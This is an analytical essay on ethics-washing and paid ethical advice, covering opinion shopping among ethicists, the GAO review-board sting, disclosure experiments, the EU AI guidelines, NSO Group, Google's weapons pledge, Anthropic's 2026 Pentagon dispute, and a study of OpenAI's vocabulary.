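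Rasmussen hesitates to say that a company does wrong by choosing an ethicist who already agrees with it, since well-argued opinions differ and requiring companies to hire their opponents would produce only constant disagreement. She is right if the company wants private guidance from somebody who shares its values. But quoting the ethicist's opinion in public is misleading, because people will assume that the company didn't choose the ethicist for that opinion.

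### Shopping for an opinion

A company that can't predict what ethicists will think can ask several and publish the answer it likes. Suppose that each qualified ethicist, judging honestly and independently, has a probability of 0.3 of approving a certain plan. A company that asks one has a 30% chance of approval. If it asks five, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17, so the chance of at least one approval is

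1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. With ten advisers it is 97%. A company that stops at the first approval will consult fewer than three of its five on average. This need not cost much. In 2001 a firm that matched businesses with academic experts offered Elliott $175 for each question he answered, and five answers at that rate come to $875.

The 83% figure assumes that the advisers judge independently. If all five always gave the same answer, the chance would be 30% however many the company asked, so the true chance lies somewhere between 30% and 83%.

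Shopping also makes an approval weaker evidence that a plan is acceptable. Suppose that half of all plans are acceptable, and that each ethicist approves 70% of the acceptable plans and 30% of the unacceptable ones. The table shows the chance that a plan is acceptable, given what the public knows about the advice.

| What the public knows | Chance that the plan is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
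| The company asked one ethicist, who approved | 70% |
| One ethicist approved, and the company could have asked up to five | 55% |
| Two ethicists refused and then a third approved | 30% |
| One ethicist approved and four refused | 7% |

The ethicists in the third row are as honest and competent as those in the second, but the public learns almost nothing from the approval, because an unacceptable plan would have been approved 83% of the time.

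The last two rows show what happens if the company has to put every consultation on a public record. If it asks five ethicists and only one approves, the record also shows the four refusals and counts against the plan. This works only if the company registers each consultation before it hears the answer. Otherwise it can ask people informally and register only those who approve. Even with advance registration, a company can use the literature to find an ethicist likely to approve and consult only that person, so its record shows no refusals. Readers would have to check what that ethicist had published before.

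### A trial of an invented device

Companies that run drug trials have a stronger reason to shop around, because they need a review board's approval before they can start. Elliott warned in 2001 that commercial review boards typically charged about $1,200 per research plan and depended on the companies that submitted the plans. Trudo Lemmens, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Toronto, told him that nothing prevented a company from seeking the most lenient board. Lemmens also pointed out that board members usually had no fixed term, so a board could drop those who objected. Elliott admitted that there was no evidence that commercial boards did worse than the volunteer boards at universities.

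The GAO tested the system in an undercover investigation that began in 2008, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. They copied its specifications from public websites and made it resemble several devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as posing a significant risk. They then sent the study plan to three independent boards, chosen because they seemed to require little paperwork.

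Two of the boards asked for material that the investigators could not fake. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and its manager worried that the device could cause infections. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions, and a member later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, then approved the trial by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board accepted the investigators' claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance.

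The investigators also set up their own review board, which consisted of a website and a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for trials involving invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired.

The board that had approved the device was Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs. CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* reports that Coast said it had discovered the fraud itself on 6 March 2009. BioWorld reported that, at the hearing later that month, Congressman Bart Stupak said nobody at Coast had looked at the data cited in support of the device. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that the FDA found several violations and that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products. Several large customers then left, and Coast closed. About 300 trials were under way with its approval.

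People in the industry disagreed about what the test had proved. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes the head of a rival commercial board, who thought the approval was an isolated failure in a system that worked. Marjorie Speers, who ran an organisation that accredits review boards, thought that some university boards could have made the same mistake. Three boards are too few to show how common the mistake is. All three were independent boards of the kind that companies pay, and two refused, so payment alone did not decide the outcome. But a company that wanted to test the device needed only one approval, and the boards didn't know one another's verdicts. An employee of one of the boards that refused later asked the investigators whether anyone else had approved it.

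### The dispute in bioethics

Elliott, a philosopher with a medical degree, wrote *Pharma Buys a Conscience* because bioethicists had spent years warning doctors about drug-company money while saying little about their own. His examples included Arthur Caplan, who told doctors not to accept industry gifts but consulted for the industry himself and ran a university centre that took money from Pfizer, Monsanto and others. Nancy Dubler, a bioethicist at a New York hospital, reportedly advised DNA Sciences, and the theologian Karen Lebacqz reportedly sat on the ethics advisory board of Geron, a company that worked on embryonic stem cells. Ronald Green of Dartmouth College did the same for Advanced Cell Technology.

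His main example was a gift that the drug company Lilly withdrew from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. In 2000 the centre's journal published a special issue on Lilly's antidepressant Prozac, in which the psychiatrist David Healy argued that makers of antidepressants sell the illness in order to sell the drug. Lilly cited the issue as its reason for withdrawing the gift, which was $25,000 a year and the largest the centre received from any company. Some bioethicists were reassured because the editors had published anyway. Others thought that if enough editors had to choose between publishing criticism and keeping a company's money, some would eventually choose the money.

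Influence is hard to prove even when there is good reason to suspect it. Later that year a Toronto hospital withdrew a job offer to Healy shortly after he gave a lecture there that mentioned his worries about Prozac and suicide. The hospital had received $1.5 million from Lilly, but its officials insisted Lilly had nothing to do with the decision. Elliott conceded that nobody could know whether Lilly had influenced it, and added that people who depend on a company's money may avoid annoying it even if it never threatens them.

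Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, had argued that ethics consultants are like auditors, who stay honest even though the company pays them because their livelihoods depend on their reputations. Elliott replied that outsiders can check an audit but can't tell whether an ethicist changed her mind for good reasons or for money. Within months Enron had collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose profits overstated by hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a profession with a reputation to protect and work that outsiders can check could fail. Coast's customers did leave once it lost its reputation, as Donaldson would have expected, but only after government investigators used forged documents to test it.

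Elliott named the boards of both Geron and Advanced Cell Technology. Geron paid for work on the ethics of stem-cell research that appeared in the scholarly literature. The Advanced Cell Technology board members whom Brian interviewed took no money, so a fee cannot have biased them. But a company can still choose whom to invite, and an invitation is flattering. Laurie Zoloth, then president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, thought the real temptations of such work were honour and status.

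In 2002 a task force convened by two professional societies, neither of which endorsed its conclusions, treated advising companies as legitimate work (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector*). Its ten members included Zoloth, as well as Dubler and Caplan, whom Elliott had listed as company advisers the year before. In *Not-So-Public Relations* (2003), Elliott complained that a task force, apparently this one, had even endorsed bioethicists advertising their services as private consultants. Youngner and Arnold (2002), in *Who will watch the watchers?*, a commentary printed with the report, called its publication a "troubling moment" for the field. The task force's membership doesn't show that its conclusions were wrong, but people who advise companies are poorly placed to persuade others that the work is harmless.

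Elliott's *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (*The Lancet*, 2005) lists articles on the ethics of recruiting homeless people (funded by Lilly), stem cells (Geron), biotechnology in poor countries (Glaxo, Merck and Pfizer) and testing antidepressants against placebos (companies that make antidepressants). The antidepressant makers had a plain interest, because a trial against a placebo usually needs fewer patients than a trial against an existing drug and is therefore cheaper, as Elliott had explained in 2001. All these authors had declared who paid them. Elliott asked whether readers could trust them anyway, and he has argued that journals shouldn't accept such articles.

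### The case for paid advice

The most direct challenge to Elliott came from the philosopher Rob MacDougall, after the editor of a leading bioethics journal took a paid post at a company selling stem-cell treatments. In *Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics* (2013), MacDougall argues that a rule against taking money makes sense only once people agree on what the job is. Society agrees that judges must be impartial, so they may not take money from either side, but nobody minds who funds lawyers for a cause, because they take sides openly. Bioethicists disagree about which of the two they resemble, and some say the field should be an advocate for the poor or the sick. Those who say this can hardly object to a colleague just for taking a side. In a comment under Impact Ethics' *Being and Becoming Compromised* (2013), MacDougall added that he opposed only a ban, and that people who distrust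 industry-funded ethicists are free to ignore them.

Elliott replied in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists* that rules on conflicts of interest are meant to stop people's finances from compromising their duties, not to make them perfectly impartial. He argued that abandoning the rules because nobody is perfectly impartial would be like giving up showers because nobody is perfectly clean. He also thought there was no need to compare bioethicists with judges. It is enough, in his view, to think of them as scholars, since nobody expects reliable data on smoking from scientists funded by the tobacco industry.

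MacDougall is right that unpaid ethicists are partial too. Elliott had served on a hospital's review board that kept approving placebo trials for severely ill psychiatric patients, over his objections. No company had hired the board, but the hospital earned income from the trials and many members ran such trials themselves. MacDougall also observed that people in government and charities take cautious positions to protect their careers.

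MacDougall's comparison of paid ethicists with lawyers is less convincing, because both sides in a lawsuit have a lawyer. Drug companies can hire ethicists but homeless volunteers can't, so payment mostly biases ethicists in the companies' favour, while their private convictions bias them in various directions. When a reader objected that arguing from belief differs from arguing for pay, MacDougall answered that some paid ethicists find companies whose aims they already share, so money doesn't explain their views. Those ethicists aren't selling their opinions, but companies may still choose them because of those opinions.

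Two practical arguments favour ethicists who consult for companies. First, they can get facts that outsiders usually lack. The ethicists Lilly hired could interview trial staff and volunteers, while most critics had to rely on what a newspaper had found out. Second, companies would still need answers if every scrupulous ethicist refused to advise them, as the bioethicist Daniel Callahan came close to recommending when he urged colleagues to avoid consulting for private firms. Companies would then turn to their lawyers, their publicity staff or the least scrupulous ethicists.

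These points justify contact with companies more than they justify fees, since the unpaid members of Advanced Cell Technology's board also saw research plans. But few people would interview trial staff and write 80 pages without pay, and a company that relied on volunteers would hear mainly from ethicists with time to spare and a salary from elsewhere.

### Does it help to disclose the payment?

The usual compromise is to allow the payment and require the adviser to declare it. Psychologists have tested whether this works, mostly with students and doctors rather than ethicists. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published the best-known experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail. The researchers assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from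 about a metre away, read the suggestion, and made a guess, earning more if it was accurate.

Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, and only some of their estimators knew this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
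| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration, measured against their own private estimates. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel entitled to push harder once they have given a warning, which the researchers call moral licensing. They also suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect. Estimators did discount the advice, but by too little and by very different amounts. Their average guess in the last column was almost exactly right only because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out, and their individual errors were larger. The drop in their earnings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical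 significance.

The jar experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes more accurate. The researchers ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses. The average suggestion was about $204,000 from advisers with no conflict, $236,000 from those with a hidden conflict and $255,000 from those who had disclosed one. Sunita Sah, a former doctor who studies disclosure, later repeated this experiment and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Neither study alone gave clear evidence that disclosure made recipients' guesses worse, but when she pooled the two, she found that it had lost them money.

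Other experimenters got the opposite result. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could gain or lose a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that both experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers knew the true value lay within a narrow range, so any answer outside it was a lie, and in one experiment the system automatically punished liars whenever a client asked for sanctions. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version with coin jars and found that reputation restrained advisers only when they did not have to disclose. An ethicist who gives a convenient opinion on embryo research can deny bias even more easily than the students could, because the opinion can't be checked the way a count of coins can.

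Professional habits seem to matter as well. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah reports that disclosure usually reduced bias among working doctors and financial advisers, who are trained to put clients first, but increased it among students playing financial advisers. Cain and Banker suspect that disclosure reduced deliberate lying more than unintentional bias. If Sah is right, disclosure should work better among hospital ethicists, who now have a code, than among business consultants who follow no shared rules.

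Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers earned a reward only if the person chose the worse lottery. When they didn't disclose this, 52% of people followed their advice to choose it. When they did, people trusted them less, but 81% followed the advice, because refusing felt like calling the adviser biased or depriving them of the reward. The effect largely disappeared when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could reconsider after the adviser had left.

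Someone who reads an ethicist's opinion in a press release feels little of this pressure, but may ignore the disclosure that the ethicist was paid. The Cleveland Clinic sent patients letters saying that their doctor had received $20,000 or more from industry. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, 57% of those who got the letter knew of the payments afterwards, but recipients trusted their doctors as much as other patients did.

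Disclosure may do the most good before anyone gives advice. *Nothing to declare* (Medical Xpress, 2014) describes an experiment by Sah and Loewenstein in which 63% of advisers accepted a conflict of interest when they could keep it to themselves and 33% when they would have to declare it. An academic who knows that every fee will appear beside her name may turn some down, particularly if the amounts appear too. Elliott complained that readers couldn't tell an author who had received a hundred dollars from one who had received hundreds of thousands.

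Disclosing funding doesn't show how a company chose its ethicist. Readers of a note that Geron funded an article learn who paid, but not whether Geron had approached other ethicists first or already knew what this one thought. An ethicist who had always agreed with the company could sign the note truthfully and have nothing more to declare.

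## What counts as ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. Many critics would accuse a company of this if it hired an ethicist for her published opinions and quoted her in a press release, even if it told no lies. Some critics mean that the company broke its commitment and others that the commitment was never sincere, though either can be true without the other.

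### From greenwashing to the EU's guidelines

Critics modelled "ethics-washing" on "greenwashing", which the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld used in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake but did little else about waste. Greenwashing works because customers can't see most of what a company does to the environment, and they can't see most of what it does about ethics either. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), which compares the two, gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

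Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, took the term "ethics-washing" from a talk that Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner criticised governments as much as companies, because officials who could not or would not regulate technology were offering ethics as the easy alternative. His main example was the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already binding law, so he asked why the Commission didn't simply call for its rights to be put into practice. Rewriting the rights as guidelines made them optional. The Commission had hinted at stricter rules later without saying what would trigger them, so companies would have to break the guidelines often and publicly before anyone made them binding.

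Wagner proposed six conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously. The people running it should involve everyone affected early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain how they reach decisions, and keep a stable list of standards that they can justify choosing. They should not let ethics replace human rights, and they should say what happens when their commitments conflict with the law.

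The best-known accusation came in April 2019 from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the 52 experts who had spent nine months writing the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines, published that month. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando were asked to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They listed research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. The final version refers to "tensions" between principles, which people should weigh and document. Companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the 52 seats, and experts in ethics held four.

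Metzinger concluded that companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some of the drafting, recommended the article to his readers and quoted his charge that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time" (Haggstrom, 2019). There is some evidence of delay. The expert group was also supposed to advise on regulation, but it had suspended that discussion the previous November because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, likewise called the guidelines a way to put off effective law enforcement.

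Academics as well as industry pressed for cuts. A section on the long-term risks of very intelligent systems was reduced to a footnote after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw over it. Metzinger also called the finished guidelines the best document of their kind in the world, in the article extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. The delay ended in 2024, when the EU adopted an AI Act that bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police and requires chatbots to identify themselves, though it doesn't cover military uses. Nobody can say whether these rules would have come sooner without the guidelines.

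### Broken promises and bad motives

In April 2024 the academic database Web of Science listed only 20 English-language documents that used the term "ethics-washing", and 15 of them defined it. The definitions broadly agree that an organisation is ethics-washing when it signals a commitment to ethics that its intentions or behaviour don't match. The signal might be an advertisement, a set of principles or a well-publicised ethicist. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of essays, adds that Palantir, Google and Facebook often fund major conferences on law, computer science and privacy.

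Some definitions of ethics-washing are based on behaviour and apply when an organisation fails to do what its ethical signals imply. Others are based on intention and apply when it sends those signals for the wrong reason, such as improving its image or heading off regulation. The Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, defines ethics-washing as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. Metzinger's definition and the one in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* are also based on intention. Some writers mix the two kinds of definition.

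Several hypothetical companies that sell facial recognition software show how much the definitions differ. The last column applies a mixed definition, assumed here to require both a bad motive and a broken promise.

| What the company does | Behaviour-based | Intention-based | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing and sells to anyone | No | No | No |
| Promises only to obey the law, and obeys it | No | No | No |
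| Sincerely promises not to supply abusive police forces, but checks its buyers badly | Yes | No | No |
| Makes the same promise only to get good press, and keeps it | No | Yes | No |
| Makes the promise only to get good press, and breaks it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company in the first row may be doing the most harm, but it is openly indifferent and deceives nobody. The company in the second row does only what the law requires. If it also advertised high ethical standards, it would be ethics-washing under the behaviour-based definition.

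Outsiders can apply a behaviour-based definition without knowing a company's intentions, by comparing what it published with what it did. But they need a promise precise enough to break. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to "innovate responsibly", which gives it a reason to stay vague. Outsiders must also decide how closely a company's conduct has to match its promises, since few organisations keep every one, and the definition alone won't distinguish a fraud from the sincere failure in the third row.

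If intention defines ethics-washing, critics can accuse a company of it for keeping modest promises in order to prevent a stricter law. Proving that intention usually takes internal documents or a witness such as Metzinger, and even an insider may misjudge other people's motives. Companies also have several motives at once, and an executive who has rationalised a harmful product believes it is ethical and so does not intend to deceive. The technologist Robin Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for a related fault, the belief that commitment to ethics and an understanding of technology make someone well equipped for the task.

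Hypocrisy overlaps with ethics-washing but is broader. The ethics professors who condemned eating meat in an anonymous survey but still ate it may have been hypocrites, but they weren't advertising themselves. The company in the fourth row is the reverse case, because it does what it says and is insincere only about why.

For most purposes the behaviour-based definition is more useful, because outsiders can gather evidence for the charge and a company can answer with its own. But the definition doesn't cover whether the advertised values are good, so a company can escape the charge by promising less.

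### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus, which can secretly take over a phone and copy its contents. In September 2019 it published a human rights policy, promising to follow the United Nations' principles for business, vet its customers and investigate misuse. In December 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that attackers had used Pegasus that July and August to hack 36 phones belonging to staff of the television network Al Jazeera.

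NSO has said that it sells only to vetted governments, to fight crime and terrorism, and that those governments choose the targets. If so, one hacked newsroom would show only that NSO had failed to take the care its policy promised. But researchers had been finding Pegasus on the phones of activists and journalists since 2016 and kept finding it after the policy came out, so NSO had ample warning that its vetting wasn't working. The messaging service WhatsApp also sued NSO over attacks on its users. In court filings made public in 2024, its lawyers cited testimony by NSO's employees to argue that the company ran most of the process and customers did little more than supply a phone number. This is ethics-washing on the behaviour-based definition, because the policy described protections that journalists didn't have.

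NSO's motive is less certain. In 2021 it published a report saying it had turned down more than $300 million in sales because of human rights concerns. A company that only wanted a document to show journalists would have had no reason to give up that much. But outsiders couldn't see which sales these were, or whether other obstacles, such as export controls, would have stopped them anyway.

### Google's weapons pledge

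In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Its executives wrote that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

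Google's removal of the pledge, which critics called a betrayal, isn't ethics-washing on the behaviour-based definition, because a company that withdraws a promise no longer signals that it will keep it. It matters more whether the pledge was ethics-washing while it stood. If Google kept to it for those seven years, a behaviour-based critic has no grounds to call it ethics-washing. An intention-based critic could say that Google always meant to keep it only until it became expensive, but the same events would have happened if Google had been sincere in 2018 and later changed its mind.

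The change replaced a flat prohibition with a judgement about oversight, benefits and risks, much as happened to Metzinger's red lines. Whoever makes that judgement can reach the answer the company wants by changing how much weight each factor gets, just as the result of Ford's memo depended on the price it put on a life. Employees who joined Google because of the pledge, and customers who relied on it, had no way to hold the company to it.

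### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, faced the opposite pressure, from a customer that wanted it to promise less. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying, or invoke a law that could compel it to provide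 Claude without the limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that it was a supply-chain risk. He made the designation under two laws. On 27 August the California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

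On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic kept its word on the two limits, so the refusal wasn't ethics-washing on the behaviour-based definition. However, the limits were narrower than the publicity might suggest. Before the dispute, the military's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so even a sincere company might not have known if its customer had broken them. Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental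 rights, but it didn't reject autonomous weapons on principle, saying instead that AI was not yet reliable enough for them.

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic rewrote another of its commitments by releasing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it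 was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. It revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its own list of versions.

There is no evidence that the deadline and the rewrite were connected, but together they show why it makes little sense to ask whether a whole company is ethics-washing. In the same week, Anthropic kept one commitment at great expense and withdrew another because being the only company to keep it might be too costly. Critics may think the second commitment mattered more, and they can accuse Anthropic of breaking faith with people who relied on it. But because the company announced the change, the withdrawal would be ethics-washing only if Anthropic went on taking credit for the pledge.

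### What a costly refusal proves

People often take a refusal like Anthropic's as proof of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its image wouldn't pay so much for it. The reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose that refusing a demand costs a company C and brings it R in reputation, while keeping its word is worth V to it for its own sake, all in the same money. A company that weighs these up will refuse only if

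V + R > C

An outsider who sees a company refuse a contract learns that its principles were worth more to it than the money it gave up minus the value of the goodwill it expected to gain. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. If a company gave up $200 million and expected $50 million worth of goodwill from refusing, its principles must have been worth more than $150 million to it. If it expected $250 million worth, they might have been worth nothing to it.

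Outsiders rarely know R. Customers, investors and staff may prefer a company that stands up to a government, and Anthropic markets itself as the cautious AI company, so it had more goodwill to gain than most. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, from 149 former judges, and from Catholic theologians and ethicists. Anthropic competes to hire its rivals' engineers, so their sympathy is valuable to it.

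But the cost was probably far above $200 million. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned sale of shares to the public. A company in a lawsuit has reason to give a high estimate of its losses, but Hegseth's order also barred every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, so the losses were bound to extend well beyond one contract. The cost is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the company expected it when it refused. Hegseth had threatened the company directly, though no American company had been treated this way before and Anthropic may have doubted that he would go through with it.

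On balance, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cared about the two limits for reasons beyond publicity, but much weaker evidence about anything else. Google also made a sacrifice when it gave up Maven in 2018, yet it withdrew the pledge in 2025. Sacrificing a lot for a commitment does not make it right, since fanatics do the same. A commitment that requires no sacrifice can still be sincere, because a company's customers may happen to want what is right.

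### OpenAI's vocabulary

Another way to study signalling is to count the words a company uses. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with research papers its staff wrote or co-wrote. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group phrases by meaning, and then read the articles and papers that mentioned ethics to see how they used the word.

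Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The word appeared most often in an announcement that OpenAI had hired a chief compliance officer, and only because his previous job title at Uber had included it. Use of "ethics" peaked in 2024, when it appeared seven times. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under the label "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text.

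Of 180 research publications, 31 (17.2%) mentioned ethics, usually three times or fewer. Two of the three that mentioned it most often had outside co-authors, which suggests that the company's researchers use the word more when they write with academics.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that talk of safety and risk has displaced talk of ethics, that this favours technical staff over social scientists and the communities AI affects, and that their results reveal significant ethics-washing. Their counts support the claim about displacement but not the claim about ethics-washing, which requires a mismatch between what a company signals and what it intends or does. The researchers measured only what OpenAI wrote. A company that hardly mentions ethics would also seem to be advertising it less. They could reply that OpenAI now uses "safety" as the signal, but they would then have to compare its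 promises about safety with its conduct.

The counts are also limited because they are yearly totals, which partly reflect how much OpenAI published. Avoiding harm is an ethical aim whatever a company calls it, and words change their meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. It usually referred to governance only in later years. The study does not compare OpenAI with any other company, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's vocabulary is unusual.

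### Ethics bashing and the rule of law

Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that rules for AI must come from outside the companies. Many critics of ethics-washing agree, and some reject company ethics altogether. Biopolitical Philosophy's August 2026 blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* called it naive and ridiculous to think that technology companies have a legitimate interest in ethics, and said they typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project.

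Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argued against both companies that misuse moral philosophy and critics who dismiss it altogether because of that misuse. She called this dismissal "ethics bashing" and traced it to three misunderstandings: critics take philosophy to be a communications strategy, treat it as a rival to political representation and organising, and write it off as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical solutions. She sees ethics as a form of inquiry, not an ethics board or a voluntary code, so philosophers can use it to ask whether there should be a board at all, or whether a law would be better.

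Her argument is persuasive as a defence of philosophy. Metzinger was doing moral philosophy when he insisted that bans on some uses of AI were non-negotiable, and anyone who says that companies ought not to delay good laws is making a moral claim. But she leaves open whether ethics can survive inside a company, and the more careful sceptics deny that it can.

In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, the philosopher Daniela Tafani argues that the stories technology companies tell about ethics present statistical decisions about people as a problem of correctable bias. This framing leaves out the idea that such decisions deny people their rights and that governments should ban them. On this view, company ethics by its nature replaces law, because an ethicist whom a company pays to improve a product has already accepted that the product will exist. The claim fits compliance officers and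 many consultants.

The charge of ethics-washing doesn't fit every company. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics. The Pentagon dispute is a clear exception. The government insisted that existing law set sufficient limits, and the company held out for more, partly because it thought the law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

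The dispute also supports a weaker version of the sceptics' case. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so the refusal could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons but not other companies' AI. Only a law or a treaty could keep all AI out of them. A company can also withdraw its own limits overnight, as Google did, whereas a legislature has to repeal a law in public.

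Voluntary commitments can lead to binding ones. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This counts against the view that company ethics always serves to prevent legislation, although legislators who start from a company's framework may write a weaker law than they otherwise would have.

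## How much power ethics boards and ethics offices have

A company that announces an ethics board implies that the board will affect its decisions. If the board has no effect, the company is signalling a commitment that its conduct doesn't match. This is ethics-washing, even if every board member is sincere. To judge the announcement, outsiders need to know how much power the board has, but they usually can't watch it at work.

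*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), by Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade, proposes a test for ethics offices, which are units that are supposed to align an organisation's work with ethical values, and for advisory boards of outsiders. The paper starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that power is the ability to influence others to do something they would not otherwise do. It uses a 1971 theory by David Hickson and colleagues to work out when an office has that power.

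### When an office has power

Hickson and his colleagues wanted to explain why some departments get their way more often than others of the same rank. They drew on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied state-owned tobacco factories. Work there was routine except when a machine broke down. The maintenance men had little formal authority over production but a great deal of influence, because breakdowns were the one thing nobody could predict, only the maintenance men could repair the machines, and production stopped until they did.

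According to this theory, a unit needs all three advantages to have any power, and having more of each gives it more power. Biddle and colleagues apply the advantages to ethics offices one at a time.

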